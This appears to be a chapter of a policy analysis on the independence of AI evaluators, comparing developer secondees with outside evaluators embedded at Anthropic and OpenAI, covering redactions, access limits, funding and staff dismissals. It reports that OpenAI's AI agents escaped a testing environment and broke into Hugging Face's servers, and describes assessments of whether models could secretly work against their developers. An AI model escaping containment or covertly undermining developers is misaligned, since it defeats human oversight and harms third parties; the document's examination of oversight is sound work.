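### Measuring bias among AI secondees

None of these studies followed AI evaluators or people on secondment, so their estimates can't serve as forecasts for a joint body. The body could collect better evidence itself, provided it began collecting when it opened.

A joint body would learn very little by comparing the final verdicts of secondees and permanent staff. If secondees passed 73% of models and permanent staff passed 63%, a gap about as large as the one among patent examiners, the body would need about 680 verdicts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 models a year, that would take 34 years.

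Individual answers would provide evidence much sooner. The body could remove the models' names, assign the answers at random to secondees and permanent staff, and compare the two groups' ratings as suggested earlier. With about 120 answers per group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in that example, where one group rated 30% of answers dangerous and the other 15%. In practice it would need more answers, because answers from the same model resemble each other and each rater has personal habits.

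A blind test like this would miss some kinds of bias. Secondees might recognise their employer's model from its writing style, and might behave better because they knew the body was checking. The blind test also wouldn't reveal whether they had avoided a test that their employer's model was likely to fail. The body could examine that by randomly choosing who proposes the tests for each model, then having an outside reviewer compare how demanding the tests are.

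## What does placing outside evaluators inside developers show about independence?

An evaluator from METR who works inside Anthropic gets no salary, bonus or promotion from Anthropic, so the company can't punish her in the ways Calder could punish Karen Holt. But Anthropic decides what she may see and can remove parts of her report. Developers made the first agreements of this kind only in autumn 2026, and so far they are better evidence of the terms developers will accept than of how well embedded evaluators work.

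The agreements followed a security failure in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). On September 12 Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" to OpenAI. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, both companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, though Anthropic later became more flexible.

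### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

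Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture from the evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that it withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other developers. If an assessment requires architectural details, Anthropic tries to share them after an internal review.

Other METR staff, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, also cannot see the team's work. This lowers the risk of a leak to a competitor, but it prevents the colleagues best placed to spot a mistake from checking the team's evidence.

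METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms are better than the ones METR had in the spring, when Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey.

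Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. The company is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None |
| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

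SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. That prospect gives an evaluator a reason to be agreeable even if it takes no money from the company. Anthropic could reduce the problem by publishing in advance what an evaluator has to do to get more access and freedom to publish.

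### What Anthropic removed from METR's November report

On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff for about 11 weeks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work was separate from the embedded programme and began well before it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Even so, the assessment is the best example of how redaction affects a report based on extensive access.

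METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to using AI in research, but considered that number very uncertain.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks was among the material removed, according to the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers could still learn that METR had seen no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months in algorithms, computing power or data. They could also see that METR wasn't confident about this, because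 its understanding had changed several times during the assessment. But without the analysis, they couldn't decide for themselves how much the doubts mattered.

Some of the evidence that stayed public was much weaker. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal Slack, employees estimated that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these estimates very little weight because employees had put little effort into their answers and one person's higher output doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

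METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, and it included a table showing readers which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, according to a German translation of the report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

METR criticised Anthropic despite the redactions. After comparing the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, METR said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. On November 10 Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models,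 so METR's report may not have prompted it.

McCandlish, like Anthropic's British managing director, defended the redactions by saying that the missing details could help other developers go faster. This is a plausible reason for hiding training methods, but outsiders can't tell whether it justifies every redaction because they haven't seen what is missing.

The embedded team's redaction terms are narrower, but they might still have allowed much of this evidence to be redacted. Anthropic considers details of its training and computing power commercially sensitive. If the agreed categories cover those details, a future report on the same question could have many of the same gaps.

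### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said they would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each organisation has a separate assignment. The table draws mainly on the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

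| Evaluator | What it will assess | Time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI approves which employees it can speak to |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Not announced | Covers one training run at first |
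| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned in 2027 | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not announced | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can redact confidential information from the reports. Under Apollo's terms, this can include evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also allows the company to request publication delays. Even a short delay could matter, because a warning about a model is much less useful after the model's release.

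OpenAI tightly controls Apollo's contact with its employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts an evaluator, the evaluator has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, but an engineer who wanted to report a manager would probably hesitate if the company had to know about the meeting first.

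Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a safety test. Apollo could look for proof in the company's records. If it found none and OpenAI refused to confirm the claim, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the assessment, but not the claim. Some rule like this is reasonable because employees can be mistaken, but it's risky because OpenAI also controls access to many of the records that might prove the employee right.

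### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. She argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Evaluators who read ordinary Slack discussions can also find problems that nobody thought to put in a formal document.

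Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI set different terms for each evaluator and often gets to approve their team members. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the alignment assessment METR proposed in October.

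Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a large omission because an evaluator could find that a test was well designed without learning whether managers had ignored its results.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the evaluators would get deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for checking OpenAI's safety claims. This is a fair defence of starting with limited projects, but Altman had promised more in September, and the company hasn't said when the evaluators will get it.

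The agreements are still a big improvement on what OpenAI offered after the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, or at most 18 working days between them. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they warned that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Six people from Apollo working for four months would have about 500 working days between them. They should be able to read far more of the evidence themselves, provided OpenAI gives it to them.

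### Who pays the evaluators?

METR, which takes no payment from developers, planned to fund the embedded team at Anthropic with its own money. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has still questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

Anthropic pays its other embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build this capacity.

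Accenture is also a major customer, with the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). On the day that Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that "meaningfully independent" evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers and take no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the first condition, although nothing suggests that its pay depends on what it finds.

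The money may matter more to Faculty than to its parent, Accenture. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, about 0.3% of the company's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose that. But a manager at Faculty whose department depended on the contract would have a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy, as a credit rating agency does with its most profitable clients.

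Anthropic accepts that paying for the evaluation directly isn't the right long-term system. It wants pooled or government funding, which it proposed in its Advanced AI Framework in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. It is paying directly for now because no settled system exists and it considers the work urgent.

The system that worked in Gujarat paid auditors from pooled money and had researchers assign them. If Anthropic and OpenAI pooled money for evaluators but kept choosing their own, they would copy only half of that system.

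### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

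The researchers didn't think contact with evaluators was the whole explanation. Korbak believed he lost his job for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its AI agents reason. Balesni said the company had punished all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

OpenAI's research leaders gave a very different account. They said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. They also said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns and that OpenAI remained committed to outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

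Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers mishandled or who received it, and it may have good reasons to keep the details private. An employee who had leaked trade secrets would also have reason to call the dismissal retaliation.

Some of the damage to evaluation occurs regardless of who is right, because an OpenAI engineer who saw the dismissals and doesn't know what is allowed will probably tell Apollo less than it needs to know. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by giving employees written rules on what they may share and by letting someone outside the company review any dismissal linked to contact with an evaluator. METR asked developers in October to allow private interviews with staff. These would also help, but only if employees trusted that the company couldn't find out what they had said.

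### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom American regulators station inside the largest banks, though it admitted that the comparison was imperfect. Banks know their own risks better than outsiders do, and resident examiners are supposed to spot dangerous behaviour before it harms the public.

Bank examiners have much more power than METR. A bank can't legally shut them out, and obstructing an examination is a federal crime. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, funds its work with compulsory fees from those banks, so no bank can stop paying because it dislikes a report. But METR can publish its findings, which partly makes up for its lack of legal power, while examiners' ratings of individual banks are normally confidential.

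Even with legal powers and secure pay, examiners can become too deferential. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report found that supervisors had deferred too much to banks, that staff were afraid to contradict their bosses, and that the search for consensus weakened their findings. One person told Beim they could see that the banks had captured supervisors within three weeks of starting the job.

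Beim relied on interviews, so his report can't show how many bad decisions this culture caused. It does show that people can come to defer to a company that doesn't pay them. METR's team could face the same pressure, since it will work every day with Anthropic employees whose help it needs.

The New York Fed struggled to fix the problem. In 2012 it dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner at Goldman Sachs who had concluded that the bank lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. Segarra said her superiors had pressed her to change the finding, while the Fed said it based personnel decisions on performance. A court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds. Segarra worked for the overseer, whereas the OpenAI researchers worked for the company under examination. A joint body therefore has to protect the employees who talk to its evaluators, and also protect the evaluators from their own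 managers.

Regulators have tried to limit these attachments by rotating examiners and restricting which jobs they can take afterward. The Comptroller's office normally replaces the examiner in charge of a large bank after five years. A 2004 law bars senior examiners, for one year after they leave, from taking a job with a bank they recently examined. In 2016 the Federal Reserve extended this restriction to more of the staff who supervise the largest banks.

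These rules would be harder for a small nonprofit to follow. METR had about 35 employees in mid-2026, so if it replaced all six members of the Anthropic team every year, it would run out of new people in about six years, even if everyone on its staff were suitable. A five-year term would be easier, but AI evaluators could become attached to their hosts long before it ended. A one-year ban on joining the host developer would burden METR less, although it might deter a few recruits.

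In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people are too few to audit a frontier developer, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and some important things will go unreviewed. This seems right, but a bigger team wouldn't fully solve the problem. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on trades in its chief investment office. Regulators had roughly 110 people stationed at the bank, but none in that office. An embedded team needs to decide for itself where to look, so the narrowness of OpenAI's assignments is a more serious limit than their length.

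### Embedded evaluators and secondees compared

| | Embedded evaluator | Developer's secondee at a joint body |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Can see how one developer trains its models and makes decisions, within agreed limits | Sees the models and documents that developers submit, and knows the home employer well |
| **Loyalty** | To an outside evaluator, though daily contact with the host can weaken it | Divided, because the home employer controls pay and promotion |
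| **Leaks** | May carry secrets to the next developer they assess | May carry secrets home to a direct competitor |
| **Coverage** | Usually one developer at a time | Several developers, except where recusal applies |

An embedded evaluator at Marlow can watch a dangerous ability appear during training and ask the engineers what they plan to do about it. Karen Holt, at the joint body, would normally see the model only when Marlow submitted it, up to 30 days before release. By then Marlow might have used it internally for months. But Holt knows from experience how engineers train a frontier model, so she may notice something odd that an evaluator who has never worked for a developer would miss.

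METR's employees are better protected than Holt because Anthropic doesn't decide their raises or hold a job for them. They still have a weaker version of her conflict, since some may hope to work for Anthropic one day and METR needs the company's permission to continue its work there. Anthropic could put the most pressure on METR by ending or narrowing the whole arrangement, but that would be much more visible than Calder quietly denying one secondee a promotion, especially since METR discloses the limits on its access.

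Leaks are less dangerous when the evaluator's employer doesn't build frontier models. If a METR evaluator learned Marlow's best training method, she would return to an organisation with no competing product to improve, whereas Holt would return to Calder, which has one. But even confidential information held by bank examiners can reach the companies they oversee. In 2014 a former New York Fed examiner who had joined Goldman Sachs obtained confidential documents from a friend still at the Fed, and Goldman eventually paid about $86 million in penalties. Banning embedded evaluators from joining the developer that last hosted them wouldn't be enough, because they could also take what they know to one of its competitors.

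Covering the whole industry by embedding six evaluators at each of five developers would take 30 people, nearly as many as METR's entire staff in mid-2026. If each team had to keep its evidence secret from the others, nobody could easily compare the five companies. Separate contracts make comparison even harder, since a problem might be found only at Anthropic because only the evaluators there had permission to look for it.

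For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and, after the companies approved which non-public details it could disclose, published a single report on the risks across all of them. A trusted organisation can therefore compare competitors without borrowing their employees or showing them each other's confidential information. It still needs every developer's cooperation, and any company that refuses can leave the comparison incomplete.
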